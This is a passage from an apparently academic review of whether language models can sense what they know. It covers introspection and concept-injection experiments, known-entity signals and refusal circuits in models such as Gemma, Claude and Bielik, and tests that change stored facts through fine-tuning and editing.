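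*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) contrasts this approach with an older one defended by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. On the older view, content is explicit only if a distinct physical symbol encodes it, so knowledge spread over shared connection weights is not explicit. Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, who took up Kirsh's idea, counted such knowledge as explicit if the system can easily use it.

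Steiner objects that a definition covering both what is accessible at a given moment and what is being accessed at that moment loses the difference between a disposition and something actually happening. In a transformer, this is the difference between the trace and the retrieval product. Steiner's own definition requires a structure whose function is to carry one particular content when it occurs. The structure can overlap with others, but it can't consist of exactly the same parts as the structure for another content. Weights that hold many facts in superposition don't meet this definition, although Steiner accepts that they can still influence behaviour.

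Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to measure how much a limited reader can extract. Let *V* be the set of predictors available to the reader, such as all linear readouts. The reader's remaining uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X* is the lowest average penalty that any of these predictors can achieve:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*)

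Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true outcome. The usable information is the amount by which *X* reduces the uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

For example, suppose a model can answer half of a set of questions. Someone who knows only this has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model can answer any given question. If the best linear readout of some activation is right 90% of the time, and always 90% confident, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the activation supplies 0.53 bits of usable information per question.

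When *V* contains every possible predictor, this measure is the same as Shannon's mutual information, which processing can never increase. Processing can increase usable information when *V* is more limited. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, though almost any reader can learn more about the plans from the decrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

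A forward pass does something similar for the weights. The weights determine whether the model will answer "Canberra", and anyone can find out by running it. A linear readout of billions of raw weights would probably reveal almost nothing about that one fact. A linear readout of a single activation partway through the run may be enough. If direct access means a readout that takes little computation, only the retrieval product is directly accessible, not the trace.

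Even in a single linear layer, getting A's answer from *W* requires retrieval. Given A's key, the retrieval is one dot product, (0.4, −0.8) · (1, 0) = 0.4. A deep model must also compute the key, which may take several layers.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reader. For example, suppose two independent activations are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model has stored the answer if and only if their signs match. A linear readout of the pair gives no usable information about whether the answer is stored, but a reader that can multiply the activations gets a full bit. The information may therefore be present, and usable by the next layer, even when a linear readout fails. A successful readout may also have detected something other than the presence of an answer, such as the familiarity of a name, which may be just as easy to read.

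### Knowing what an outsider cannot

Philosophers use "privileged access" for the special way people are supposed to know their own minds. For example, I can know that I am in pain without studying my own behaviour, and nobody else can know it that way. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, distinguish two families of theory. In one, introspection is an inner sense, separate from the thoughts it monitors, which would give access without inference. In the other, people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's.

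Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* sets a strict standard for genuine introspection, which is that people can't be mistaken about whose state they are reporting. Zakharova argues that language models don't meet it, because their self-reports rest on public text that could equally support a judgment about another system. On this standard, a model that says it knows the capital of Australia because models of its size usually do is inferring this about itself the same way it could about any other model.

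Direct access is easier to test if it is defined by comparison with an outsider. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues say that a model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same or less computation. When they had models reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, the models could appear to introspect by a looser definition while failing this one. Li proposes a similar comparison in *Introspective Interpretability*, where a model has to explain itself better than a second model with equal resources and access to the first one's inputs and outputs.

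A model would have privileged access to its stored facts if its predictions about which questions it can answer were more accurate than those of another model that has seen the same record of its past answers. By this standard, the people Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues tested had no useful privileged access to their memories, since the general difficulty of the questions was a better guide than their own judgments.

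Whether a model has privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Anyone with the weights can run the model using the same amount of compute as the model itself, so if that is allowed, no model can have privileged access to anything. Li avoids this by limiting the second model to inputs and outputs, and expects models to do well in such comparisons because their structure gives them direct access to their own computations. Singh and colleagues reply that every language model has this kind of access because of its architecture. All of its computations work on its own activations, including the one that decides whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They also require a second-order process, which takes a representation of another computation in the system as input and can fail independently of that computation, for example by assigning the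 wrong confidence to a right answer.

Singh and colleagues also state the privileged-access condition in terms of information: the input should carry little information about the state that the model reports, and the activations should carry a lot. By Shannon's measure, this is impossible in an ordinary run, because the model computes its activations from the input and processing can't add information. The condition makes sense only for a reader with a limited ability to extract information, which is how they apply it in practice. In one of the experiments they re-examined, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. A test of privileged access therefore compares readouts that take little computation.

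None of this settles whether the access is non-inferential. A forum post, *Introspection in LLMs*, suggests requiring the judgment to arise within one forward pass, because a model that has written some tokens can read them back and infer things about itself from them. This requirement excludes inference from the model's own output, but not the kind that interests psychologists, since a model could estimate from a name's familiarity that it knows something about the person before writing any tokens.

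### Noticing an injected activation

Recent claims that language models have direct access to their own states come largely from concept injection experiments, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the running activation. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

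Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected an injection without being able to name the concept. Qwen's wrong guesses were usually "apple", which made up more than 85% of them under some conditions. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while right ones came later, after about 43 words when the researchers injected the vector at layer 35. In many replies, the first word already committed the model to having detected something. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but named the concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers.

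Detecting that something is there without knowing what it is sounds like Hart's monitor. The first version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper did argue for direct access, but by this they meant that the models were not inferring the injection from how odd the text seemed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls this kind of inference "probability matching". With the bread vector active, an ordinary conversation that never mentions bread looks unlikely to the model, which could conclude that something has interfered with it.

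Lederman and Mahowald compared questions about the model itself with a third-person prompt. In the third-person prompt, the model read a conversation between a researcher and another AI model and had to say whether that other model had an injected thought. They still injected the vector into the model doing the reading. For injections in some of the earlier layers, models reported a thought much more often when asked about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as a sign of direct access.

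Lederman and Mahowald withdrew that interpretation in the revised version. The third-person prompt was also much longer than the first-person one, and when they lengthened the first-person prompt to match, reports of injections in the early layers became rare there too. They then wrote a short third-person prompt, in which Qwen had to judge a separate system called "Chat". Reports were far more common than with the long third-person prompt, though still often less common than in the first person. The remaining gap is some evidence for direct access, but they think the results are too sensitive to the prompt for them to be confident.

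Even the claim of detection is open to dispute. *Introspection or entropy?*, another forum post, reports that an injection can make a model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this in 20 unrelated questions. But when they asked, in the same setup, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, Qwen said yes in up to 12–16% of cases, compared with 30–60% when asked about its own injected thoughts. A bias towards "yes" therefore seems to explain some of the reports, though not most.

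Singh and colleagues tested another explanation by adding trials in which they tampered with the prompt instead of the activations. Three open models could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of tampering, so they may detect irregularities in general rather than monitor their internal states in particular.

The reports also depend on how willing a model is to make them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. The added information presumably made the model more willing to report injections, rather than improving its ability to sense them a hundredfold. A model's statement that it doesn't know a fact could likewise reflect reluctance to answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

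More important for memory, all these experiments concern activations. Later layers can easily reach the injected vector because it is already part of their input. Its effects can outlast the injection because the model keeps and reuses activations from earlier tokens, but the weights don't change. A model that notices such a vector has not detected a stored fact. The experiments do suggest that a transformer can signal that something is present separately from signaling what it is. A monitor for facts would need to do the same for something that exists only in the weights.

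### Does the contrast collapse?

There is a short argument that a transformer could never have such a monitor. A judgment of knowing is computed from activations, and weights affect activations only by multiplying other activations, apart from some added constants that are the same for every question. The weights that store a fact therefore influence a judgment only when they multiply activations derived from the prompt. If retrieval means a cue acting on stored weights, then every judgment that depends on the trace depends on retrieval, and trace access is a form of accessibility.

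The premises about weights are correct. The weak step is the definition of retrieval, because retrieval has to produce the answer or some part of it. The recognition matrix is made of weights and needs a cue, but its score contains no part of the answer. It fails as a monitor of the trace because it doesn't depend on the weights that produce the answer, not because it needs a cue.

People's memories also need cues. Hart's participants read a question before judging whether they knew the answer, and a computer needs a file's name to look it up in a directory. If needing a cue ruled out direct access, psychologists could have rejected trace-access theory without running an experiment. They disagreed about what happens after the cue is given, and researchers could disagree about the same thing in a transformer.

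Letting a monitor read the weights directly would not help much. A monitor that took the numbers in *W*, (0.4, −0.8), as input still couldn't tell whether anyone had stored fact A, because storing other keys and values can produce the same two numbers. To find out what *W* returns for A, it would have to apply *W* to A's key, which the layer already does. A judgment can also follow changes in the trace without any direct reading of the weights.

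The argument therefore doesn't rule out causal dependence, which requires only that the judgment change with the trace by a route other than the answer. Whether a transformer has such a route depends on what else the relevant weights produce. The two-fact example has none, because *W* returns only a single number, the answer. Once that number is fixed, nothing later can depend on *W*. In a real MLP layer, each neuron adds a vector of thousands of numbers to the running activation. A neuron that helps to produce "Canberra" could push the activation towards that word and, in another direction, towards a signal that the country's capital is known. Later layers could then use the signal without using the answer.

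## Judgments of knowing formed partway through the forward pass

Some language models compute a signal of this kind, although it concerns a name rather than a single fact. This known-entity signal is an activation that differs between names the model can recall facts about and names it cannot. It appears before the model starts its answer and can affect whether the model answers, which makes it the best candidate so far for Hart's monitor.

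### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found the signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

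They then examined the running activation at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of directions from a long fixed list:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Each *d*ⱼ is a direction, *a*ⱼ is how strongly it is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate sums and sums that use many directions, so most of the *a*ⱼ are zero for any one activation. The few directions in use often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

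The researchers scored each direction by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The best directions worked for all four types of name. The one for unknown names was active on Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, and on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

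To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers steered it by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation during the run. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about names it doesn't know. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost every such question, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. Refusals became much rarer when the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-name direction. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

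The autoencoders learned their directions from the base model, before chat training taught the model to refuse. The signal therefore did not arise to produce refusals, and chat training seems to have connected it to them later.

The signal also affects retrieval. Each attention layer has several units called heads, and some heads in layers 18 and 20 copy attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, and adding the known-name direction to an unknown name increased it. Hart and Reder both proposed the same order for people, with an early judgment helping to determine whether a search goes ahead.

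Steering had less effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names, and steering shifted its reply only a little.

### Refusal by default

In 2025, researchers traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies with an apology for not finding a record of him. The directions that lead to this "can't answer" response are active by default whenever a user asks a question, and directions for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, directions for known names and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name directions, and the model answers "Basketball". Raising the known-name directions for Batkin made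 the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The known-name directions were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers weakened them enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

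The circuit is only part of the explanation. The interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations, and raising the unfamiliar-name directions did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The Karpathy case also shows that it is uncertain what known-entity signals depend on. Names a model can recall facts about also appear often in its training data, so a signal that separates them from unknown names could depend on the stored facts, the frequency of the name, or something else.

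### What the signal could be reading

There are three main possibilities, and each corresponds to one of the psychologists' theories.

- **Exposure to the name.** The signal reflects how often the name, or names like it, appeared in training. This is cue familiarity.
- **The retrieval product.** The signal reflects how much information about the name the model has already retrieved, whether or not it is right. This is accessibility.
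- **The stored association.** The signal depends on the weights that hold the fact, by a route that doesn't pass through the answer. This is trace access.

| What the signal reads | Earliest point it can appear | Famous name, attribute never learned | Steering towards "known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | When the model has combined the name's tokens | High | The model answers but gains no facts |
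| Retrieval product | When some information about the name has arrived | High if other facts, or wrong answers, come up | The same, unless the direction carries part of an answer |
| Stored association | When the cue reaches the weights that hold the fact | Low | The model answers whether or not the fact is stored |

Steering is the weakest of these tests because it shows how later layers use the signal, but not what earlier layers computed it from. A change in the model's behaviour after steering therefore doesn't show that the signal normally depends on what the model has stored. The random sports do suggest that the known-name directions carry no particular answer.

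A famous name about which the model lacks a particular fact is a better test, and such cases are common. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes that web pages mention a famous bridge thousands of times but seldom give the year it opened. It also finds that the gap between knowing a name and knowing dates about it widens as names become more prominent. Models answered as many as 37–47% of questions about founding years incorrectly, compared with under 1% for capitals.

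In the question "When was the player LeBron James born?", the activation at "James" cannot depend on the word "born", because "born" comes later and attention never draws on later positions. A signal at "James" can therefore reflect at most whether the model has facts about LeBron James, and perhaps facts involving dates, but not whether it has stored his date of birth in particular.

A judgment about one fact therefore has to form after the model has processed the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a judgment at a token between the question and the answer in an earlier Gemma chat model. The best direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. This direction was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed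 or unknown matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it may represent the general idea of something being unknown.

### Familiar names without reliable facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity with factual accuracy in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. Brzezinka asked the models who or what something was, using names that were famous, real but obscure, or invented. There were 42 of each kind for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

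A linear readout separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Simpler measures of how concentrated the activity is in a few MLP neurons need no training, and the better of two reached 0.95 to 1.00. One such measure is Σ *pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is neuron *i*'s share of the layer's total squared activation. The measures separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so any oddness of the invented names as strings can't explain the result.

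The models' answers were much less reliable. The judge counted an athlete as correct only if all five sampled answers were right. By that standard, the four models, from smallest to largest, got 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes right. A more lenient standard, which ignored harmless omissions and cut-off sentences, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Familiarity was close to its maximum in a model that could reliably describe hardly any of the athletes, so the signal can't be a measure of whether the model will answer correctly.

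The signal seems to track exposure, but it could also track retrieval. The smaller models usually identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won, so they had retrieved at least some true information. A signal that measured the amount of retrieved information, right or wrong, would also have been high.

Comparing right and wrong answers about famous athletes holds fame roughly constant, but the results were inconsistent. The linear readout reached 0.93 in the largest model, but that comparison included only nine athletes with wrong answers, and Brzezinka treats the figure as no more than suggestive. In the smallest model, where right and wrong answers were most evenly balanced, the readout reached 0.58, lower than a readout trained on shuffled labels.

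*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether the signal increases with popularity. The test used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places, sorted into ten bands by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. In seven models trained heavily on Polish text, the familiarity score rose with page views, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In five Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was never above 0.11, although the score still separated real names from invented ones.

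Two of the Polish models began as general-purpose models, so they can be compared before and after the extra training. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in one and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other. Exposure explains this easily, because more Polish text means more encounters with popular Polish names. But models also learn facts from the same text. In the largest Bielik model, the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular. The score still helped predict errors in two models after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the type of name. This might reflect something beyond exposure, but page views only roughly measure how often a name appears in training text.

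The same work includes a more thorough steering experiment, on Gemma-4-12B. Without steering, the model declined 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% of questions about obscure or invented ones. Adding a familiarity direction at layer 30 eliminated refusals about unfamiliar athletes, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies. Subtracting enough of the direction raised refusals about famous athletes to 100%. Steering against a different direction, at layer 44, halved refusals about unfamiliar athletes but didn't change refusals about famous ones, which suggests that the decision to refuse is partly separate from familiarity and forms later. The steering acted at every position while the model wrote, so it doesn't prove that refusals normally depend on familiarity in this way.

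Models can also have the signal without using it. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never declined in 1,600 answers each, though a readout of their activations separated real names from invented ones. Gemma-4-12B declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about real cities. Whether a model declines therefore depends on what it was trained to decline as well as on what it recognises.

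False recognition also occurs in more recent models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of synthetic names. A judgment based on overlap with real names could produce these errors, but one that depended on stored facts about the person should not. The recognition matrix similarly gave its highest score to a key halfway between two stored ones. These were verbal claims, though, and a model may claim recognition for reasons unrelated to a known-entity signal.

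### Wrong answers that look like recall

Comparing famous names with obscure ones makes it hard to tell exposure from the retrieval product. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) helps by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. One kind is a guess, as when a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston says that she was born in Portland. The other draws on a strong association, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

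They collected about 12,300 answers each from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked attention from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was greater than the average change for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

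They then trained readouts to separate right answers from each kind of error. For comparison, they did the same with the name's Wikipedia page views alone. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Basis for the prediction | Right answers vs unassociated errors | Right answers vs associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Activation at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
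| Page views of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the model's activations did, so much of what the readouts detected in those cases could have been exposure. Page views did not help identify associated errors, because these mostly concern popular names, as right answers do. The activations still helped a little with associated errors, so they contain more than exposure, but the extra information is too weak for a reliable monitor.

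Associated errors and right answers were expected to have similar attention from the name, because the classification used it. But they were also alike in ways the classification did not guarantee. Activations at the name were about equally large for associated errors and right answers, and smaller for unassociated errors. Activations at the last token overlapped heavily for associated errors and right answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations show whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

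Accessibility theory predicts this result. In Koriat's experiment with strings of consonants, wrong letters raised people's judgments much as correct ones did, and here a wrong but well-supported answer looks like a right one. The result is evidence against the idea that a monitor detects the right answer's trace, but it doesn't rule out every kind of trace access, because the association between Obama and Chicago is also in the weights. A monitor could correctly detect that association without helping to determine where Obama was born.

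The basis of a judgment can also differ from one question to the next. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained readouts on 12 models to predict whether an answer the model had already given was right. They then blocked attention from the key words of the question and checked whether each readout's prediction changed. Predictions that changed depended on information from the question. The others hardly changed even when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its answer.

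The verdicts that depended on the question mostly concerned popular names, and the model's answers were more often right in those cases. The verdicts that depended on the answer alone were more common for obscure names. A readout that judges an answer only by signs of its quality, such as how plausible it sounds, is not checking the model's memory for the fact. Like confidence that a model caches after answering, these verdicts come too late to be what Hart had in mind. But they show that a single readout can be accurate for different reasons on different questions, so we can learn little from its average accuracy about what information it uses.

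### Where the yes-or-no judgment forms

Most of these signals are readouts that researchers trained. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied the model's own judgment instead. They asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a question correctly and defined the judgment as

*J* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

To find where the judgment forms, the researchers used causal tracing, but measured recovery of the yes-or-no judgment rather than of the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model. For 40 questions and six wordings of the request, the peak was always at layer 20 or 21 of 28. Recovery also peaked late in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

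Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects for facts about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. Fu and colleagues take the later peak as a sign that the model is judging its knowledge rather than recalling a fact. This is plausible, but the depths alone don't establish it. The model has to prepare the word "yes" at the end of the prompt whatever information the answer is based on, so restoring late activations there will restore the judgment. In Fu and colleagues' results, the late effects are mainly at the tokens after the question, while restoring activations within the question has its largest effects in the early and middle layers. Tracing therefore seems to have found where the model settles on "yes" or "no", and the information behind that choice may have come from much earlier.

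Two further results fit this interpretation. One of the six wordings put the request in the third person, and its signal peaked at layer 21, within one layer of the peak for the original wording. The depth of the peak therefore gives no sign of a special route for judgments about oneself, although two different computations could finish at the same layer. The late signal also appeared in all four combinations of a right or wrong answer with a yes or no judgment. This comparison used only ten examples from Qwen2.5-14B, but we would expect this result if the late layers carry the verdict, since a model has to reach a verdict whether or not it is right.

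The experiments on what changes the judgment are more informative about its basis. The researchers used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge whether it could answer. They first selected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. *J* averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when at least four-fifths of them were the same. The overall correlation was modest (0.24), but the pattern again resembles accessibility, because an answer that comes up consistently raises the judgment even if it is wrong.

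For another set of questions, they added short texts before the question and excluded any that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average *J* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| True related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| False related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

False sentences raised the judgment more than true ones, although the model then answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Unrelated words sharply lowered the judgment without making the answers any worse. The weights were the same throughout, so these changes in the judgment can't reflect changes in what the model had stored. Without a comparison with the model before its training in judgment, we can't tell whether that training created this sensitivity or only preserved it. The judgment may depend partly on the trace, but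 it evidently also depends on the surrounding text.

### Does a mid-pass judgment read the trace?

No experiment described so far shows that a transformer has direct access to a memory trace, if direct access means reading the trace itself. Judgments of knowing come closest if it means access that takes little computation, because a linear readout of one activation can separate known names from unknown ones after about a fifth of the layers. But that readout uses an activation rather than the trace.

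The known-name directions also partly meet Hart's requirement that the monitor detect an answer without retrieving it. They seem to carry no particular answer, since raising them makes models invent one. But Hart's theory also requires that no other activation carry the answer at that point, and nobody has shown this. The directions detect a familiar name, or perhaps the presence of some facts about it, and the Karpathy case shows that this can differ from having the fact in question. On privileged access, an outsider using Wikipedia page views could judge what the model knows nearly as well in many cases, though the activations have a small advantage among popular names.

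A signal that comes before the answer isn't necessarily direct, because retrieval also begins early. Hochman and colleagues found that, within the first quarter of their layers, two models had usually processed a name enough to answer a question about it. Those were different models, so the comparison is rough, but a signal at layer 9 of 26 could easily come after some attributes have reached the name. Even a signal that came before all of them might reflect exposure, which is available as soon as the model has put the name together. A late judgment could also be direct, because information from the stored association could reach it without passing through the answer.

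The remaining sense is causal dependence. Whether it holds depends on which weights produce the signal. Suppose one neuron stores fact A. Its key is (1, 0) and its value is (+1, 1), where the first number in the value is the answer and the second is a signal that the answer is known.

| Change | Answer for A | Signal for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 1 |
| Erase the neuron's key | 0 | 0 |
| Erase the key, then restore the answer in a later layer | +1 | 0 |
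| Erase only the answer in the neuron's value | 0 | 1 |

In this design, the signal depends on weights that also produce the answer. When the key is gone, restoring the answer doesn't bring the signal back, as trace access predicts. The signal would count as a reading of the trace even if it appeared in the last layer. But the reading is limited. In the last row, the signal stays on when only the answer is gone, because the two share the neuron's key but not its value.

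Sharing a key is also not enough if the key serves many facts. The Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues found, for example, affects recall of many facts about him. A known-entity signal from such a neuron would depend on weights that recall needs, but it would still be high for a famous person whose birthplace the model had never learned, because those weights give access to everything about the person. To read the trace of one fact, the signal has to depend on weights that matter for that fact and not for the name in general. Steering and readouts can't show whether it does, because they leave the stored fact unchanged.

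## Whether the judgment follows when the stored fact is changed

Researchers can test whether a model's judgment causally depends on a stored fact by changing the fact and checking whether the judgment about the same question changes too. The reverse test keeps the weights fixed, and therefore the trace, and changes the text around the question. Any change in the judgment must then have a source other than the trace.

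### Teaching new facts

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on factual questions and their answers. They measured how many questions each model answered correctly and how well *J*, the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether it could answer, separated those questions from the ones it got wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates they report.

| Model | Correct answers | AUROC of *J* | Questions it claimed it could answer |
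|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 25% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 58% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 17% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 66% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 70% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 82% → 87% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 83% → 74% |

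Accuracy rose in all seven models, yet four of them claimed to be able to answer fewer questions than before. AUROC fell in six. The two smallest models could hardly judge their own knowledge to begin with, so their AUROC had little room to fall. Qwen2.5-3B judged its knowledge fairly well before the change, but barely better than chance afterward.

However, using fine-tuning to change a trace can also damage other things. In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but its accuracy on 1,000 other questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. The AUROC of *J* fell to about chance on both sets, because the model now judged almost every question answerable. The probability the model gave to its own answers also became a worse predictor of whether they were right, and its AUROC on the other questions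 fell from 0.730 to 0.541. That probability involves no separate judgment of knowing, so the training must have disturbed more than a link between the trace and the judgment.

For a fairer test, Fu and colleagues used a gentler kind of training. They corrected only the wrong answers in the model's own responses and trained it only on the corrected words. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 68.0% to 96.6%, and accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same (67.2% and 67.9%). The AUROC of *J* still fell, from 0.702 to 0.575 on the training questions and from 0.688 to 0.603 on the others. Damage to other answers therefore can't fully explain the drop in AUROC.

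The error rates from this experiment also imply that the model claimed it could answer 81% of the training questions before it learned the new answers and only 68% afterwards. If the judgment simply followed the trace, this share would have risen. The share could still have risen for newly learned facts and fallen more for facts the model had already learned.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC only measures how well the judgment ranks questions against each other, so it can't settle that last point. Suppose a model knows fact A and then learns B and C.

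| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | *J* = 0.80, known | *J* = 0.80, known |
| B | *J* = 0.20, unknown | *J* = 0.40, known |
| C | *J* = 0.30, unknown | *J* = 0.45, known |
| D | *J* = 0.50, unknown | *J* = 0.50, unknown |

Before the change, A is the only fact the model knows and has the highest judgment, so AUROC is 1. Afterwards, A still ranks above D, but B and C rank below D, so AUROC falls to 0.33, although the judgment rose only for B and C, the two facts the model learned.

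Conversely, the judgment can look perfect even though it did not respond to the change. If the model learns only D and no judgment changes, both known facts rank above both unknown ones, and AUROC stays at 1. To find out whether a judgment follows the trace, researchers have to compare *J* for the same question before and after the change.

### Editing 200 facts

Editing changes the trace more selectively than fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts in a single batch with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several MLP layers. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, while the AUROC of *J* fell from 0.594 to 0.553. On 1,000 unrelated questions, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%, and AUROC from 0.726 to 0.709.

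The fall in AUROC on the edited facts is weak evidence by itself, because the model got only about seven of the 200 facts right before the edit, and an AUROC based on seven correct answers has a standard error of about 0.11. The AUROC after the edit is more informative. After the same method was applied to all 200 facts, the model gave the new answer for about 128 and failed on about 72. A judgment that depended strongly on the trace should have separated the two groups, but the AUROC was 0.553, with a standard error of about 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

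An edited fact may also leave a weaker trace than one learned in ordinary training. Hasegawa (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that on tasks requiring semantic understanding, editing tends to raise the probability of the answers less than it raises accuracy. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that weight-editing methods consistently leave models more uncertain. If the trace is weaker, a low judgment of an edited fact could accurately reflect that weakness.

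Edits can also disturb a model's judgments about facts that weren't edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it on other facts, where it had to choose between its own earlier answer and a different one in a passage. Anand averaged the error rate over progressively larger sets of questions, starting with those where the model's preference was strongest. This average rose by 0.107 after cautious fine-tuning and by 0.102 after editing with MEMIT. Random weight changes of the same size as the fine-tuning edits raised it by only 0.005.

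The fine-tuning edits did not change the model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to tell which of its choices are reliable without becoming less capable in general. The model is weighing its memory against a document here, so this isn't a judgment of knowing in Hart's sense. But the result means that a change in the judgment after an edit is weak evidence that the judgment reads the edited trace, unless judgments about other facts stay the same.

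### Training a judgment to follow the weights

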